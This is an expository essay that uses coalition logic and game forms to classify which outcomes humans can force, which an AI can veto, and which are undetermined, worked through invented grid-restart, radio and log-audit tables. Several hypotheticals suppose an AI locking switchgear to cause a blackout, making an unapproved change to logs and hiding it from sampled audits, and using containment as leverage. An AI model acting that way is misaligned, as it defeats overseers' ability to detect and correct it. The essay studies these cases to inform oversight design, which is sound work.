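# Which outcomes humans can force, which an AI can block, and which need both

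## What does it mean to force or block an outcome?

Coalition logic is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about no matter what everyone outside the group does. The logician Marc Pauly developed it around 2000, with voting procedures and similar rule-bound interactions in mind. Its characteristic formula, [C]φ, means that the group C has a joint strategy for bringing about φ.

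If one group is all humans and the other is an AI system, outcomes fall into those humans can secure alone, those the AI can prevent, those that need both sides, and those neither side can settle. The concepts behind this classification are standard in logic and game theory, but nobody appears to have published the classification itself or applied it to a deployed AI system.

### A power failure with two choices on each side

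Suppose a fault has shut down a regional power grid. The human operators can restart it manually, station by station, or follow a restart plan from an AI system. The AI either supplies the plan or withholds it, and the operators must commit their crews before they know which.

| | AI supplies the plan | AI withholds the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans restart manually** | slow restoration | slow restoration |
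| **Humans follow the plan** | fast restoration | continued blackout |

Crews can restore power by hand without the AI, but this is slow. If they wait for the AI's plan, they will restore the grid quickly once it arrives, but they will restore nothing if it never does.

A table like this is a *game form*. It lists the result of every combination of choices but leaves out the players' preferences. The right-hand column is therefore the same whether the AI withholds the plan out of hostility or because of a safety rule. Adding preferences would turn the game form into a game and help predict what happens, but we can work out who can force or block an outcome without them.

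The table has three possible end results: *slow*, *fast* and *blackout*. An *outcome* is a set of end results, and φ stands for any such set. For example, the outcome "power is restored" is the set {slow, fast}, and its opposite is {blackout}. A *coalition* is a set of agents who choose together. Here H is the coalition of all humans and A is the AI. Treating humanity as one coalition is an idealisation, since real people may have no way of agreeing on a coordinated choice.

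The basic vocabulary is then:

- H *forces* φ, in symbols [H]φ, if H has a choice that yields φ whatever A does.
- A *blocks* φ, in symbols [A]¬φ, if A can force the opposite of φ.
- φ is *jointly reachable*, in symbols [H,A]φ, if some combination of choices by H and A yields φ.

Humans (H) can force an outcome if every cell in some row satisfies it, and the AI (A) can force one if every cell in some column does. Humans can force "restored" because power is restored in both cells of the manual row. They cannot force "fast", because the manual row never gives a fast restoration and the other row gives one only if the AI cooperates. The AI can block "fast" by withholding the plan, since neither cell in that column is a fast restoration. Together, humans and the AI can reach "fast" in the bottom left cell.

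The AI can also force "restored", because the column in which it supplies the plan contains only slow and fast restorations. So the humans and the AI can each force the same outcome. The AI can block a fast restoration by withholding the plan, but this does not let it keep the power off, because the humans may have chosen to restart manually.

Forcing and blocking here refer only to ability. A coalition may have a choice that forces φ even if it doesn't know it has one, doesn't want to make it, or would break the law by making it.

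To force an outcome, H needs one choice that works against every choice of A. A weaker condition is that H has some reply that works for each choice of A, but H may then have to see A's choice first. Game theorists call the strong condition α-effectivity and the weak one β-effectivity. Pauly (2001) shows the difference with a three-player table in his doctoral thesis, *Logic for Social Software*. Player 2 can get a certain result whatever the others do, but only by picking the middle column when player 1 picks the first row and the left column when player 1 picks the second. No single column works against both rows, so player 2 is β-effective but not α-effective for that result. Players 1 and 2 together are α-effective for it.

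Coalition logic uses the strong condition. That seems right for humans facing an AI, because a guarantee that requires humans to see the AI's move first is doubtful when the AI's behaviour is hard to inspect.

### Effectivity functions

Instead of searching the table again for every outcome, one can list once and for all the sets of results that each coalition can guarantee. That list is an *effectivity function*, E. Let N be the set of all agents, σ_C a joint choice by the coalition C, σ_rest a joint choice by everyone else, and o the function that takes a full set of choices to its result. Then

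X ∈ E(C) if and only if there is a σ_C such that, for every σ_rest, o(σ_C, σ_rest) lies in X.

For the power failure, the smallest sets that each coalition can guarantee are these:

| Coalition | Smallest guaranteed sets |
|---|---|
| H | {slow}; {fast, blackout} |
| A | {slow, fast}; {slow, blackout} |
| H and A together | {slow}; {fast}; {blackout} |
| nobody | {slow, fast, blackout} |

Anyone who can guarantee {slow} can also guarantee any larger set that contains it, such as {slow, fast}. Humans have the entry {fast, blackout}, although nobody would aim for it, because following the plan ensures that the restoration is not slow. As Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini explain in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, these entries express power in a negative sense. Being effective for X means being able to exclude every outcome outside X, which leaves open which outcome in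 X will occur.

Effectivity functions come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and collective decisions. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, credits them to Moulin and Peleg in 1982 and Abdou and Keiding in 1991. There, the agents are voters trying to force an election result, and the function describes how a voting rule distributes veto power. In a majority vote among three people, for example, any two can force either result, but one alone can force neither. If passing a motion requires all three votes, each person can block it.

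Pauly attached an effectivity function to every state of a process, so that the result of one interaction is the starting point of the next, and designed a logical language for describing such processes. In that language, [C]φ is true at a state if the set of states where φ holds is one that the group C can guarantee from there. His first version, published in 2000, covered only what a group can do in a single move. The thesis and the 2001 article added formulas for what a group can achieve or maintain in the long run, and the axioms that later authors cite come from a 2002 paper. Alternating-time temporal logic, a relative of coalition logic, also deals with events over many moves.

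What H and A can each do alone does not always determine what they can do together. Pauly's thesis has a small example with two game forms, in which two players have two choices each. In the first, three of the four cells give result s and one gives t. In the second, all four cells give s. In both game forms, either player alone can force s and neither can force t, but together they can reach t only in the first. So even if we know that humans cannot force an outcome and that the AI can block it, we still have to check separately whether they could achieve it together.

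### Principles that hold in every game form

The first principle is monotonicity. If φ implies ψ, then [C]φ implies [C]ψ. For example, humans can force a slow restoration, which is a kind of restoration, so they can force "restored".

Next comes superadditivity, the principle that separate coalitions can combine their guarantees. If C and D have no member in common, then

([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ).

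In the power failure example, humans exclude a slow restoration by following the plan, and the AI excludes a blackout by supplying the plan. Only a fast restoration remains, so humans and the AI can force it together, although neither can alone.

Safety is the principle that every coalition C can guarantee that some outcome occurs, written [C]⊤, where ⊤ is the condition that always holds. Liveness is the principle that no coalition can guarantee a contradiction, written ¬[C]⊥.

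Safety and superadditivity imply that a coalition never loses power by growing, because at worst the new members add nothing to what it can guarantee. In particular, [H]φ implies [H,A]φ, meaning that humans and the AI can together force whatever humans can force alone. Pauly mentions an apparent counterexample from robot football, where a team may lose its ability to win if a broken robot joins it and keeps blocking the opposing goal. He adds that a different model may avoid the violation. The obvious one treats the broken robot as an agent outside the coalition, since it does not choose together with the others.

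The last principle concerns all agents at once. Whatever they cannot bring about together is certain not to happen:

¬[N]φ → [∅]¬φ.

Here ∅ is the coalition with no members. It has no choice to make, so [∅]φ holds exactly when every cell of the table satisfies φ. Suppose we add "instant restoration" to the conceivable results of the power failure, but no cell contains it. Then H and A cannot produce it even together, and it does not occur whatever they choose. Pauly calls this rule N-maximality.

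These principles imply that humans cannot force an outcome that the AI can block. Suppose that [H]φ and [A]¬φ both held. Then H could make a choice that guarantees φ while A makes a choice that guarantees ¬φ. The table has one result for that pair of choices, and that result would have to satisfy both φ and ¬φ. In symbols, superadditivity would give [H,A](φ ∧ ¬φ), which liveness forbids. So [H]φ and [A]¬φ never hold together, a property that Pauly calls regularity.

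If humans cannot force φ, the AI may still be unable to block it. An outcome that humans cannot force and the AI cannot block is *undetermined*. The power failure example has no undetermined outcomes.

### A gap in the representation theorem

The principles so far follow from the definition of a game form. Pauly also claimed the reverse in his thesis, in a result known as his representation theorem. It states that every effectivity function that satisfies monotonicity, superadditivity, safety, liveness and N-maximality belongs to some game form. If he is right, then for any list of powers that satisfies these principles, some table of choices produces exactly those powers.

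Goranko and colleagues found that this fails for some infinite cases. Their counterexample has a single agent and the natural numbers as possible results. The agent can guarantee any infinite set of numbers but no finite one, while the empty coalition can guarantee every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. This function satisfies all the principles. But in a game form with one agent, each choice leads to one particular number, so the agent could guarantee the set containing only that number, which is finite.

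They traced the error to a step about the empty coalition. The proof needs someone to carry out that coalition's strategy, but the coalition has no members. Their repair adds the condition that whenever all agents together can guarantee that the result is in a set X, they can also guarantee one particular result in X. Effectivity functions that meet this condition are *truly playable*, and they are exactly the ones that belong to game forms.

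The correction has little effect. When there are finitely many results, the old conditions already imply the new one, so a table like the one for the power failure needs no change. Goranko and colleagues also show that coalition logic has the same valid formulas before and after the correction. The extra condition needs checking only in models of an open-ended future with infinitely many possible results.

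### Assumptions about choices

The definition of a game form contains three assumptions that Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, argue are too strong as general assumptions. *Seriality* means that every coalition always has a choice. *Independence* means that any choice available to one coalition can be combined with any choice available to a separate coalition. *Determinism* means that everyone's choices together fix a single result.

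One of their examples violates independence, determinism and seriality. Adam and Bob are shut in a laboratory where toxic gas may soon leak, and there is one gas mask. Either man can put it on, but they cannot both do so, which violates independence. The man without the mask may live or die, which violates determinism. In the model, neither man has any action left once one of them is dead, which violates seriality.

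Seriality is the least troublesome assumption here. When an agent has no actions left, the usual remedy is to let it do nothing and count that as its only action, and Li and Ju grant that this seems to cause no problem. The remedy also gives a sensible result when humans have the least power. If H has only one row in the table, [H]φ holds exactly when every cell satisfies φ, so humans have the same power as the empty coalition.

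Independence matters much more, because regularity depends on it. Li and Ju describe a room with two people and one chair. Either person can sit, but not both at once. They define an action as guaranteeing φ if φ holds in every result the action can actually lead to, ignoring combinations that cannot occur. The first person can guarantee "the first person sits", and the second can guarantee the opposite by taking the chair. Li and Ju prove that superadditivity fails, and in this example regularity fails too.

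The same thing can happen on the grid if we add a third option to the invented table that lets the AI lock the switchgear. While the lock is on, manual restart is impossible and the blackout continues. If the table leaves out "manual restart while locked" because it cannot occur, humans still count as able to force "restored", since manual restart works whenever it is possible. But the AI also counts as able to block "restored". A classification built on this reading would treat restoration as something humans can guarantee, even though the AI can prevent it.

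The remedy is to describe the choices as attempts. Humans can always *try* to restart manually, but if the AI has locked the switchgear, the attempt fails and the result is a blackout. Humans then can no longer force "restored", which is correct. Li and Ju object to treating actions as attempts in general. They argue that it makes every combination of actions available, so the model cannot express that two people cannot sit on one chair. They also argue that it fits poorly with determinism, because it is unclear who gets the chair when both try. The first objection matters little for a question about guarantees, because an action that the other side can make impossible should not count as a secure option. The second objection holds, so the modeller has to specify how each clash of attempts ends.

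The remaining issue is determinism, because the agents' choices don't always settle the outcome. Two people throw dice and the higher number wins, or someone tilts a table and a vase on it may or may not fall. The standard answer is to add an agent called "nature", whose choices decide such matters. Li and Ju repeat a complaint of the logician Marek Sergot: when somebody throws a vase out of a window and it breaks, it is strange to think that nature contributed. The complaint is fair as a remark about agency, but adding nature works as a formal device. It does complicate the definitions above, because H and A are no longer all the agents. Suppose that the AI's plan restores power quickly only in calm weather. Then H and A cannot force "fast" even together, yet "fast" is not certain to fail. The rule about what all agents cannot bring about therefore applies only to H, A and nature combined,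 and [H,A]φ has to mean that humans and the AI can guarantee φ whatever nature does.

In their follow-up paper, *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024), Li and Ju accept that each assumption is reasonable in suitable settings. Seriality holds if doing nothing is always possible. Independence holds in rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more generally when the actions are attempts. Determinism holds, at least on a large scale, once nature is counted as a player. Keeping or dropping each assumption gives eight logics, and Li and Ju give complete axioms for all eight. In *The Lattice of Coalition Logics Between MCL and CL* (2026), Wang and Dou study all the logics between Li and Ju's minimal logic and Pauly's. They find infinitely many that keep seriality but fall just short of Pauly's, some because independence fails,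 some because determinism fails and some because both do.

N-maximality requires both seriality and determinism, and superadditivity requires independence. To keep Pauly's principles, a model of humans and an AI therefore has to include the AI's ways of disabling human action among the AI's choices and treat chance as an agent.

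## What are the four classes, and do they overlap?

The simplest proposal sorts outcomes under four descriptions: humans can force φ, the AI can block φ, φ comes about only if both cooperate, or neither side can settle φ. In the notation of coalition logic, the formulas are:

| Proposed class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Humans can force φ | [H]φ |
| The AI can block φ | [A]¬φ |
| Only both together can bring about φ | [H,A]φ ∧ ¬[H]φ ∧ ¬[A]φ |
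| The game form is not determined with respect to φ | ¬[H]φ ∧ ¬[A]¬φ |

The cooperation formula holds when some combination of choices yields φ, but neither humans nor the AI can force φ without the other.

The three classes other than the cooperation class cover every outcome. By the regularity principle, humans cannot force an outcome that the AI can block, so the top two classes do not overlap. The bottom class contains every outcome in neither of them. Any outcome that humans and the AI can bring about only together must therefore also belong to one of these three classes.

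### Where the overlap lies

In the power failure, the AI can block a fast restoration, but neither side can force one alone. Fast restoration therefore belongs to two classes, "only both together" and "the AI can block".

Cooperation can also overlap with the undetermined class. Suppose the operators and the AI must each tune to one of two radio channels at the same moment, and the restart plan gets through only if they pick the same channel.

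| | AI picks channel 1 | AI picks channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans pick channel 1** | plan arrives | no plan |
| **Humans pick channel 2** | no plan | plan arrives |

Humans cannot guarantee that the plan arrives. The AI cannot block it either, because humans may have picked the same channel. Its arrival is therefore undetermined, and humans and the AI can bring it about only together. This invented table has the same structure as matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. Pauly uses it as an example of a game in which neither player has a winning strategy. A game form leaves out preferences, so the structure is the same even though the coin players want opposite results and the humans and the AI may both want the plan to arrive.

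Some reachable outcomes that humans cannot force don't need cooperation. For example, if the AI alone controls whether to send a warning message, humans cannot force the message and the AI can block it. But the AI can also send it without help, so this outcome is not in the cooperation class.

"The AI can block" has a different defect, because it includes every impossible outcome. For example, [A]¬φ is true when φ is an instant restoration, but counting this as a power of the AI would be misleading, since an instant restoration is impossible whatever the AI does.

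In a determined game form, one with no undetermined outcomes, the AI can block every outcome that humans cannot force. Every outcome in the cooperation class is therefore also in the class "the AI can block". The cooperative label adds only that the AI also needs the humans to bring the outcome about.

### The repaired partition

The classes no longer overlap once cooperation is dropped as a class and impossible outcomes get their own. The formulas are standard, although no published source seems to group them this way. The right-hand column sorts all eight sets of results from the power failure into these classes.

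| Class | Formula | Outcomes in the power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can force | [H]φ | slow; restored (slow or fast); not fast (slow or blackout); not slow (fast or blackout); any result at all |
| AI veto | [H,A]φ ∧ [A]¬φ | fast; blackout |
| Undetermined | ¬[H]φ ∧ ¬[A]¬φ | none |
| Out of reach | ¬[H,A]φ | the empty set, which includes "instant restoration" |

Every outcome falls in exactly one class. If no combination of choices yields an outcome φ, then φ is out of reach. It belongs to no other class, because humans cannot force it, it fails the reachability condition for an AI veto, and it is not undetermined, since any choice by the AI blocks it. If some combination does yield φ, then humans can force it, the AI can block it, or neither is true. These three cases are the remaining classes, and they do not overlap because regularity rules out humans being able to force φ while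 the AI can block it.

"Blackout" is an AI veto in this table because humans cannot force a blackout when both of their options restore power if the AI supplies the plan. An AI veto can therefore be a safeguard or a threat, depending on φ. The result depends on which options the modeller included. If humans could also do nothing, and power stayed off whenever they did, they could force a blackout.

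The proof assumes that H and A are the only agents. If the model includes chance as a third agent, "out of reach" means only that humans and the AI together cannot guarantee φ. The formula for "undetermined" then also needs the condition [H,A]φ, which holds automatically when there are only two agents.

### How the description of an outcome affects its class

The classes have a natural order: out of reach, AI veto, undetermined, humans can force. If φ implies ψ, the weaker goal ψ is in the same class as φ or a later one. This follows from applying monotonicity both to that implication and to its contrapositive, ¬ψ implies ¬φ. For example, "fast restoration" is an AI veto, but humans can force the weaker goal "restoration".

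*Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026), a preprint on what coalitions are unable to do, proves a related result for a single coalition. If the coalition has the same kind of power over a narrow outcome and over a wider one that includes it, it has that kind of power over every outcome in between. The order above gives the same result for the repaired classes. For example, if "power is back within an hour" and "power is back within a week" are both AI vetoes, then so is "power is back within a day". An analyst who finds the same class at both ends of a range of deadlines doesn't need to check the deadlines in between.

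This also means that no one can answer a question such as "can humans restore power without the AI?" until someone specifies how quickly and how completely they must restore it. Humans are more likely to be able to do it alone if the outcome is loosely described.

### Nine control profiles

The class of φ doesn't fully describe who has power over φ. For example, slow restoration and restoration of any kind are both in the class "humans can force", but humans can prevent only the first. This difference appears only when we also classify ¬φ.

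The *control profile* of φ consists of the truth values of [H]φ, [H]¬φ, [A]φ and [A]¬φ, which together show who can force φ and who can force its opposite. These four values have sixteen possible combinations, but regularity excludes seven of them.

We can count the rest with the repaired partition. Suppose φ is neither certain nor impossible. Then some combination of choices yields φ and another yields ¬φ, so neither is out of reach. That leaves three possible classes for each. The class of φ settles whether humans can force φ and whether the AI can block it, and the class of ¬φ settles the other two questions, so there are at most 3 × 3 = 9 profiles.

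The invented examples in the last column show that all nine occur. Each group of symbols between slashes represents one human choice, and each position within a group represents one AI choice. A plus means φ results, and a minus means ¬φ results.

| Control profile | Class of φ | Class of ¬φ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide | humans can force | humans can force | + + / − − |
| The AI decides | AI veto | AI veto | + − / + − |
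| Either can secure φ | humans can force | AI veto | + + / + − |
| Both are needed for φ | AI veto | humans can force | + − / − − |
| Only humans can secure φ, and neither side can secure ¬φ | humans can force | undetermined | + + / + − / − + |
| Only humans can secure ¬φ, and neither side can secure φ | undetermined | humans can force | − − / + − / − + |
| Only the AI can secure φ, and neither side can secure ¬φ | undetermined | AI veto | + + − / + − + |
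| Only the AI can secure ¬φ, and neither side can secure φ | AI veto | undetermined | − + − / − − + |
| Neither side can secure φ or ¬φ | undetermined | undetermined | + − / − + |

In the power failure, humans decide whether the restoration is slow. Either side alone can secure some kind of restoration, but a fast restoration requires both sides, as does a blackout.

The radio channels have the profile in the last row. If we add a manual restart that always works, and assume that power otherwise returns only when the plan arrives, "power is restored" has the profile in the fifth row. Humans can now guarantee restoration, but neither side can guarantee a blackout, because a mismatch of channels depends on both. Humans need at least three choices to have this profile. If they had only two and one always yielded φ, the other would have to yield ¬φ whatever the AI chose, because otherwise the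 AI could force φ. Humans could then force ¬φ too, which would give them full control. By the same reasoning, in the other profiles where just one side can secure just one result, that side needs at least three choices.

In a determined game form, both φ and ¬φ are determined, so only the top four rows are possible. Either one side decides, both sides can secure φ, or both sides can prevent it.

### One coalition or two

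Wang's classification also has four categories, but it concerns a single coalition. The coalition has *full control* if it can force whichever of φ and ¬φ it chooses, *positive determination* if it can force only φ, *adverse determination* if it can force only ¬φ, and *full inability* if it can force neither. For any outcome φ, a coalition falls into exactly one category, because the categories cover every combination of whether it can force φ and whether it can force ¬φ.

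Some of Wang's examples apply directly to a human and an AI. If several monitors can each trigger an emergency shutdown, any one of them can force a shutdown, but none can prevent one alone. If a board needs unanimous consent, any member can block a motion, but none can pass one alone. If the monitors are one human and one AI, either can force a shutdown. If the two make up the board, both must consent to pass a motion.

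Wang also works out what each category implies for the coalition of everyone else. If one side has full control, the other has full inability. If one side has positive determination, the other has either positive determination or full inability. If one side has adverse determination, the other has either adverse determination or full inability. If one side has full inability, the other can be in any of the four categories. This again makes nine profiles (1 + 2 + 2 + 4). In determined game forms, one side's category fixes the other's, so only four profiles remain.

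Wang applies full inability to AI containment. Under this proposal, a confined AI that cannot force a breach might still be able to force the absence of one and use that as leverage. A robust sandbox may therefore have to leave the AI unable to force either outcome.

The leverage argument holds when only the AI can force "no breach". If humans can force it too, the AI gains little by threatening to withhold its own guarantee. Making the AI unable to force either outcome doesn't protect humans, because they may be equally unable, as with the radio channels. A better first requirement is that humans can force "no breach". By regularity, this implies that the AI cannot force a breach.

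### Refraining and contributing

"The AI cooperates" can mean that it does not obstruct something humans could otherwise do, or that it contributes something they lack. Both meanings fit the invented table below.

| | AI's first option | AI's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attempt a restart** | power restored | blackout |
| **Humans do nothing** | blackout | blackout |

Suppose the AI's first option is to leave the switchgear alone and its second is to lock it. The operators can then restart the grid by themselves unless the AI interferes. If the first option is instead to send the operators an access code and the second is to send nothing, they cannot restart the grid without the AI's help.

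In both cases, the AI can veto restoration, and achieving it requires both sides. No formula of coalition logic can distinguish the two cases, because the truth of [C]φ depends on the effectivity function, which depends only on the results in the cells. Changing how the AI's options are described doesn't change those results, so every formula keeps its truth value.

The operators could restore power alone after switching off an obstructive AI, but they could not restore it after switching off the AI that holds the access code.

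To represent this, the modeller has to mark one of the AI's options as the default, meaning what happens if the AI does nothing or isn't there. Humans need only the AI's restraint if they have a choice that yields φ when the AI takes the default; otherwise, they need its contribution.

People can disagree about which default to use. Suppose an AI has balanced the load on a power grid for ten years and then stops, causing a blackout. If the default is a world without the AI, it has withdrawn a contribution, but if the default is its normal operation, it has disrupted a working system. The game form gives no reason to prefer either default.

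### Initiating, preventing and voting

The distinction between forcing and blocking is older than coalition logic. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, Coleman (1968) analysed legislators' formal power to initiate or prevent action. If φ is "the legislature acts", the power to initiate action corresponds to forcing φ, and the power to prevent it corresponds to blocking φ. A member may have one power without the other.

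Coleman also considered the power of the whole body to act. In his analysis, the structure of the United Nations Security Council nearly immobilised it from the start, and enlargement reduced its power to act still further. Joint reachability is a much cruder notion. "The Council acts" was jointly reachable both before and after the enlargement, because the Council could act if enough members agreed. Likewise, the formula [H,A]φ does not specify how difficult it would be for humans and an AI to cooperate. Coleman cautioned that power under the rules is useful for predicting behaviour but not sufficient, and the same is true of the four classes.

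Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, contrast the view of voting power as influence over the result with the view that it is a share of a prize divided among the members of a winning coalition. They object to the second view because the result of a vote is often a public good or a public harm, which may affect everyone, and they note that Coleman later took up this point. The classes of forcing and blocking belong with the first view, since an outcome such as restoring electricity to the grid affects everybody.

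The closest earlier idea to the control profiles is the theory of *simple games*, which model yes-or-no votes. *The Topology of Simple Games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) defines a simple game as a division of all coalitions into winning and losing ones, where a winning coalition still wins if it gains members. A coalition wins if it can enact the proposal.

Suppose that humans hold some of the votes and an AI holds the rest, and let φ be "the motion passes". Humans can force φ if their votes form a winning coalition. They can force ¬φ if the AI's votes form a losing coalition, since the motion then fails whenever all humans vote no. The same conditions hold for the AI with the roles reversed. This gives the following profiles:

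| Human votes alone | AI votes alone | Control profile of "the motion passes" |
|---|---|---|
| win | lose | humans decide |
| lose | win | the AI decides |
| win | win | either can secure φ |
| lose | lose | both are needed for φ |

These are the four profiles of determined game forms. The theory of simple games has terms for rules that exclude some of these profiles. A game is *proper* if a coalition and its complement never both win, and *strong* if they never both lose. If a game is both proper and strong, exactly one of the two always wins.

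The profile can depend on who holds which votes, even when the rule stays the same. Valentiner and Volić describe a rule with four voters in which a coalition wins if it includes at least one of the first two and at least one of the last two. If humans hold the first two votes and the AI holds the last two, a motion needs both sides to pass. If each side instead holds one vote from each pair, either side can pass the motion alone.

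Swapping φ and ¬φ also changes the profile's name. If conviction requires every juror's vote, any one juror can prevent it. Valentiner and Volić observe that the US jury system can therefore count as a game that is either not strong or not proper, depending on which verdict the modeller treats as winning.

The word "blocking" has two senses in this literature. Valentiner and Volić define a blocking coalition as a losing coalition whose complement also loses, which corresponds to "both are needed for φ". *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008) requires only that the complement loses, so a coalition that can pass the motion may also count as blocking. Valentiner and Volić slip into this wider sense when they discuss dual games, in which a coalition wins exactly when its complement loses in the original game. The wider sense matches [A]¬φ, because an AI that decides whether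 φ occurs can block it.

A game form can include choices that a simple game leaves out. One is abstention. Felsenthal and Machover point out that an abstention by a permanent member of the Security Council has a different effect from either a yes or a no. A game form can also include choices that are neither for nor against the outcome, such as which radio channel to use. In a simple game, a yes vote never hurts the motion and a no vote never helps it, so a coalition's best way to pass the motion is to vote yes, and its best way to stop it is to vote no. As a result, a simple game never leaves "the motion passes" undetermined, however humans and the AI divide the votes.

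## When can neither side settle the outcome?

Outside yes-or-no votes, each side's best option may depend on what the other side picks. If neither side can learn the other's choice in time, the outcome may be undetermined.

### An audit that covers only some of the logs

Suppose an AI system makes an unapproved change in one of k activity logs. Human auditors can inspect m of the logs, and they notice the change if they open the altered one. Neither side knows which logs the other chooses. The following table shows this invented example with three logs and two inspections.

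| | AI changes log 1 | AI changes log 2 | AI changes log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans inspect 1 and 2** | found | found | missed |
| **Humans inspect 1 and 3** | found | missed | found |
| **Humans inspect 2 and 3** | missed | found | found |

Neither side can settle whether humans find the change. Each row of the table is a human choice, and each column is an AI choice. Every row contains a miss, so humans cannot force a find, and every column contains a find, so the AI cannot block one.

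The same holds whenever humans inspect m of the k logs and 0 < m < k. Humans can't force φ, because the AI may have changed a log they don't inspect. But the AI can't block φ either, because humans may inspect the log it changed. If humans inspect every log, they can force φ, and if they inspect none, the AI can block it. With a hundred logs, φ is therefore in the same class whether humans inspect one log or ninety-nine.

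With k = 2 and m = 1, the audit has the same table as matching pennies and the two radio channels. If both sides want the restart plan to arrive, they can solve the radio problem by agreeing on a channel beforehand. But in the audit, announcing the inspection beforehand would show the AI where to hide the change.

Both examples depend on what each side can see. If the AI cannot block φ, then for each choice it makes, humans have a reply that yields φ. If humans cannot force φ, then for each choice they make, the AI has a reply that yields ¬φ. An outcome is undetermined exactly when each side could get its way if it saw the other's choice first. In game theory terms, humans are β-effective but not α-effective for φ, and the AI is β-effective but not α-effective for ¬φ.

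In the example, the AI has to change the logs. If it could leave them alone, it could block "humans find a change" by doing so. The outcome to classify would then be "no change goes undetected", which is still undetermined when 0 < m < k.

### The row-or-column test

*From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) defines a game form as determined if, for every set of results φ, its table has a row with only results in φ or a column with only results outside φ. In a determined game form, then, either the row player can force a result in φ or the column player can block it.

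There is a way to check this by counting. If a table has r different results, there are 2^r sets of results. Each set belongs to exactly one of three groups: humans can force it, the AI can force its complement, or neither is true. Since every set has exactly one complement, the second group has as many members as there are sets the AI can force. So

(sets H can force) + (sets A can force) + (undetermined sets) = 2^r.

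Bordais and colleagues give five small example tables, I1 to I5. The counts for three of them are below, with slashes between the rows. Humans choose the row and the AI chooses the column.

| Game form | Cells | Sets H can force | Sets A can force | Undetermined sets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | x y / y x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| I2 | x x / y z | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| I5 | x x z / x z y / z y y | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

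I1 is matching pennies. Every row and every column contains both x and y, so each side can guarantee only that the outcome is in the full set {x, y}. The sets {x} and {y} are therefore undetermined.

I2 has the same structure as the power failure, with x as slow restoration, y as fast restoration and z as blackout. Humans can force five sets and the AI can force three, which accounts for all eight.

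In I5, each side can guarantee {x, z}, {y, z} and the full set. The undetermined sets are {z} and {x, y}. Each row and each column contains z exactly once, so if z means "found" and x and y mean "missed", I5 is the audit with three logs and one inspection.

In the counting test, a set is determined if the row player can force it or the column player can force its complement. Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus (2017), in *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle*, warn that it is not enough for just any player to be able to force the set or its complement. Their counterexample is the table x y z / y z x. The column player can force any set of two results, while the row player can force only the full set. So for every set, one of the players can force either it or its complement. But the row player cannot force {x, y}, and the column player cannot force {z}, so {x, y} is undetermined.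 Of the eight sets, the row player can force one, the column player can force the complements of four, and the other three are undetermined.

Simultaneous choice alone doesn't make an outcome undetermined. The table I4, x y z / y x z / z z z, is matching pennies with an extra option for each side that always yields z. Suppose x means that the restart plan arrives over the radio, y means that it doesn't, and z means that someone has cancelled the exchange. The AI can now block "the plan arrives" by cancelling, and humans can force "the plan arrives or someone has cancelled". Each side can force four sets of results, and 4 + 4 = 8, so I4 is determined. Bordais and colleagues prove that no turn-taking game, written out as a table, has rows and columns that contain the same sets of results as I4's, so I4 is not just a turn-taking game in another form.

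Determinacy also affects whether a game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by switching alone. Le Roux and colleagues prove that every determined two-player game form with finitely many results has a Nash equilibrium whenever the players' preferences contain no cycles. If φ is undetermined, and humans want φ while the AI wants ¬φ, there is no equilibrium, because whichever side loses could have won by choosing differently. In the audit, if humans find the change, the AI could have hidden it by choosing a different log. If humans miss the change, they could have found it by choosing a different log.

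### Taking turns

If one side moves first and the other sees that move before choosing its own, one of them can always settle the outcome. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) show in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* that under any such order, exactly one of two opposing coalitions can achieve its goal, and that a coalition never loses power by moving later.

The argument for longer games with finitely many turns works backwards. At the last turn, the side to move can pick a result that suits it if there is one, which determines who can win from each position at that turn. The side that moves just before can aim for a position it can win from, which determines who can win from each position one turn earlier, and so on back to the start.

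One side has a winning strategy for a very wide range of goals, even in an endless game, which has no last turn to work backward from. According to *A Brief History of Determinacy*, a long series of results culminated in 1974, when D. Anthony Martin proved this for every goal that is a *Borel set*. These goals can be built from conditions that are settled after finitely many turns, such as "power is back by the tenth turn", using "not" and countably many steps of "and" and "or". "Power eventually returns", "the AI never disables the alarm" and "every blackout eventually ends" are all Borel.

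Some goals fall outside Martin's theorem. Gale and Stewart showed in 1953 that in some endless turn-taking games, neither player has a winning strategy. Their proof relies on the axiom of choice and does not explicitly define the goal. Nobody is likely to run into such a goal when describing what an operator wants from an AI.

"Taking turns" here means each side sees the earlier moves. If the AI changes a log on Monday and the auditors choose their sample on Tuesday without knowing where the change is, the audit still counts as simultaneous. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, recommend simultaneous games for modeling distributed systems whose moves stay hidden until their combined effect appears.

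Bordais and colleagues extend the result on turn-taking games to games with simultaneous moves. Their games are played on a graph, and each state has its own table whose cells are the possible next states. If every one of these tables is determined, the whole game is determined for every Borel goal.

The proof compares the game with a version in which one side moves first at every state and the other side replies. The hard part is to show that the side that replies loses nothing if it can no longer see the first move. For example, in the table I3 (x x z / x y y / z y z), an AI that sees the row might answer the first two rows with x and the third with y. These replies lead only to x or y, so humans have no row that avoids both. Since I3 is determined, the AI must then have a column that contains only x and y, and the middle column does. If the AI picks that column without seeing the row,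 it may reach a different state than its reply would have reached, but always one that some reply could have led to, and its original strategy wins from all of those.

If the AI can win the turn-taking version by replying to the humans' moves, it can also win the simultaneous version. Humans can use the same strategy in both versions because they move first in the turn-taking one, without seeing the AI's move. Martin's theorem then shows that one of the two sides has a winning strategy.

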